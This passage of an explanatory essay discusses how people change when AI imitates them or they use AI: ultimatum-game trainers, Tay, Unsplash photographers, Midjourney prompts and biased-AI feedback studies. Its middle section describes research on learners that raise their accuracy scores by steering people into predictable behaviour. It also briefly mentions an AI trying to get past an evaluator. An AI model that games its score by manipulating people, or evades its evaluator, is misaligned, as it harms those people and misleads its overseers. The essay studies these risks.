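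Behavioral cloning would instead use the same choices to produce a responder, which might accept or reject offers on its owner's behalf. In this example, it would reject 30% of the $3 offers, although the owner normally rejects only 15%. The owner might approve of those extra rejections when only a 15-cent bonus is at stake. But the 2023 paper cites research in which people accepted more unfair offers when more money was at stake, so the owner might be furious to learn that the AI had rejected $3,000 out of $10,000.

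Inverse reinforcement learning could extend the mistake to other choices. Suppose it assumes that each dollar the other player gets beyond the responder's share bothers the responder as much as losing k dollars. Accepting $3 leaves the other player $4 ahead, so it is worth 3 − 4k dollars to the responder, and rejecting it is worth zero. A person who rejects the offer must then have a k above 0.75. A literal learner would infer that this person would rather they and a colleague get $30 each than get $100 while the colleague gets $200. A teaching-aware learner could attribute the rejection to the wish to train an AI, but it would also discount the rejections of people who really do dislike getting less that strongly.

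The two readings call for different data when developers use imitation to align a machine. Developers who want it to act as a person ordinarily would need recordings from people who are not thinking about the machine, because the altered choices make the copy less faithful. Those choices may be more useful if the machine is meant to act as people think it should. However, participants had only a few cents at stake, which is a weak test of a principle. They also did not know how the AI would learn, so they were endorsing whatever they imagined it would do with their choices.

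The second aim also gives more influence to people who want to use it. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users were also showing a machine how they wanted it to behave. Treiman told GovTech about a milder case. On social media, she swipes quickly past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them.

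Even well-meaning people may try to teach a machine different values. Treiman and colleagues give the example of allocating donated kidneys, where some people give most weight to time on the waiting list and others to age or urgency. They also worry that doctors might train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses. Fairness is unusually easy to judge in the ultimatum game, because nearly everyone agrees that $5 each is fair. In most other settings, it would be harder to tell whether someone is correcting a machine's values or imposing their own.

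### Better predictions from more predictable people

Former trainers kept playing the new way, which also made the training data harder to check. Suppose engineers train a model on the altered choices and test it on the same people three days later. The model will predict their choices well because they still play the way they did when they were recorded, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that these people had always played that way.

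A company could bring about such a change on purpose. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, analyze the case of internet platforms that sell predictions about their users. The error of a prediction is

error = what the person does − what the model predicted

Data scientists normally treat people's behavior as fixed and try to improve the prediction. But a platform also decides what its users see and when, so it can influence what they do. Suppose it predicts that someone will watch 60 minutes of video tonight, but without autoplay they would watch only 40. If autoplay keeps them watching for 55 minutes, the prediction error falls from 20 minutes to 5, even though the model has not improved.

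Influence can even achieve what no improvement to the model could. The expected squared error of an ordinary prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited training data, because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from having too little data. Noise is the part of a person's behavior that no model can predict from the available information. Suppose a viewer watches 20 minutes on half of all evenings and 60 on the rest, with no pattern. The best prediction is 40, which is wrong by 20 minutes every time. A better algorithm cannot reduce that error, but a platform that got this viewer to watch 40 minutes every evening would reduce it to zero.

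Shmueli and Tafti describe this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for causes, in which do(B) stands for an intervention B by the platform. The notation distinguishes what people do when the platform intervenes from what they would have done anyway. High accuracy measured after do(B) doesn't show how accurate the predictions would have been without it, which can mislead the platform's business customers. For example, a company that makes a stress-reduction app might buy predictions of which users are at high risk in order to help them. The platform could make those predictions accurate by making the users more stressed.

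Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the means and a financial motive to make people's behavior easier to predict by changing it, and that data scientists need a way to study the practice. They do not present new evidence that platforms do this. The argument also applies to a home robot scored on predicting each morning whether its owner wants tea or coffee. The robot can raise its score by studying the owner's habits, or by putting the coffee on a high shelf so that the owner chooses tea more often.

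A robot could learn to change the behavior of the people it copies without understanding why this helps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the data they will later receive. An incentive to change that data can exist without affecting a learner whose training only improves its score on current data. The incentive stays hidden until something about the training method rewards results over a longer period.

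Adding a second, outer training process can reveal a machine's incentive to make people more predictable. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a home robot and each month replaces the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. One version happens to put things back in ways that push its owners into a fixed routine. Its predictions become more accurate, so the company copies it, and after a few months most of the robots do the same. This happens even though no robot planned it and the company selects only for accuracy.

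Krueger and colleagues tested for such incentives with a simple game in which one action lowers the learner's score now but raises it in the next round. A learner meant to maximize only its current score should never choose that action. Some learners began choosing it when an outer process compared learners over time and copied the more successful ones. In a simulation of a recommendation service, learners with a strong outer process also scored better by changing their users. The researchers then moved learners between environments during training, so that the benefit of changing users went to a different learner. This removed the unwanted behavior in their tests. A company could similarly score each robot on households it had never served.

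Behavioral cloning from fixed recordings gives a learner no such incentive. Training penalizes poor predictions of the recorded actions, and because the learner can't change the recordings, it can lower the penalty only by predicting better. Whatever movement a robot predicts next in Zeus's video, his hands will spread the sheet the same way.

Many systems fall between these cases. Developers may train a model on fixed recordings, release it, record people who use it and train the next version on the new recordings. The data are fixed within each round of training, so changing people can't improve the model's score in that round. But if the developers keep whichever training method scores best over several rounds, they can become the outer process themselves. A model rewarded during use for how people respond has a more direct incentive to change them, as would a planning AI that tried to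 get past the evaluator in Christiano's game.

### Drift without an incentive

People can also become more like a machine without making its imitation of them more accurate. Suppose a kitchen robot always works 20% slower than the person it copies, and the person cooks beside it and closes a tenth of that gap each month. In the first month, the person becomes 2% slower. Engineers then retrain the robot on new recordings, and it again works 20% slower than the person. If this repeats every month, the person works about 18% slower after ten months than at the start. The robot's copy is no more accurate than before, so an accuracy score would not improve as the person slowed down and would not reveal the change.

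Several studies have measured how people change around AI systems outside the laboratory or over repeated use. The clearest about demonstrators concerns photographers. In 2020, the image platform Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared contributors whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. Those in the dataset left the platform at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. The variety and novelty of the contributions also changed.

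These photographers are demonstrators, because image models learn to produce pictures like theirs. They reacted to becoming training data mostly by withdrawing, whereas the ultimatum-game players tried to teach the AI something. Withdrawal also changes the data, because if people who object to AI training stop contributing, later models will learn from those who don't mind or haven't noticed. This was not a randomized experiment, so the two groups of contributors may have differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect from people who sell pictures for a living.

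*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) describes how users of Midjourney, a program that generates pictures from written prompts, rewrote their prompts to get better results after seeing what the program produced. Over successive attempts, the prompts converged on particular traits. Users might have noticed that they had left out details they cared about, or they might have learned which style of writing made the program produce good pictures. The researchers found initial evidence for both explanations.

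Adding a missing detail to a prompt, such as the color of a dog, clarifies what the user wants, while adding a phrase the program happens to respond well to mostly adapts the prompt to the program. The users were not demonstrating anything when they wrote these prompts, so their behavior is only analogous to demonstrator adaptation. It would become a problem for imitation if a developer trained a new model on the prompts as examples of how people naturally describe pictures, because the model would learn a way of writing that people had adopted for the old one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn against this. Unlike people's brief adjustments to a robot's gaze, the change can last, because users can carry a successful style of prompt from one picture to the next.

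*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Glickman and Sharot, found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and called 53% of the groups sad. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this slight tendency and called 65% sad. Other people who made the same judgments and then saw the network's answers gradually became more inclined to answer "sad". Glickman and Sharot found similar effects in other tasks, including one that used a popular image generator.

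There is no sign that the demonstrators, who supplied the network's training data, changed because a machine was learning from them. The people who changed were a second group, who learned from the machine. The experiment therefore shows two parts of a loop: a machine exaggerates a human tendency, and people adopt the exaggeration. Completing the loop would require training a new machine on the second group's answers.

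The effect can last after people stop using the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis. Although they could do this well without help and the AI's mistakes were easy to notice, people who had worked with a biased AI went on making its mistakes when they worked alone. The newer paper finds that warning people about possible AI errors reduces the effect.

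Participants in these diagnosis experiments used an AI but did not have to train another one. In a hospital, the same doctors could easily do both. If engineers trained the next diagnostic model on the decisions of doctors who had worked with the previous one, some of the old model's mistakes would enter the new data as human judgment. A test against those doctors' decisions would then count the mistakes as correct.
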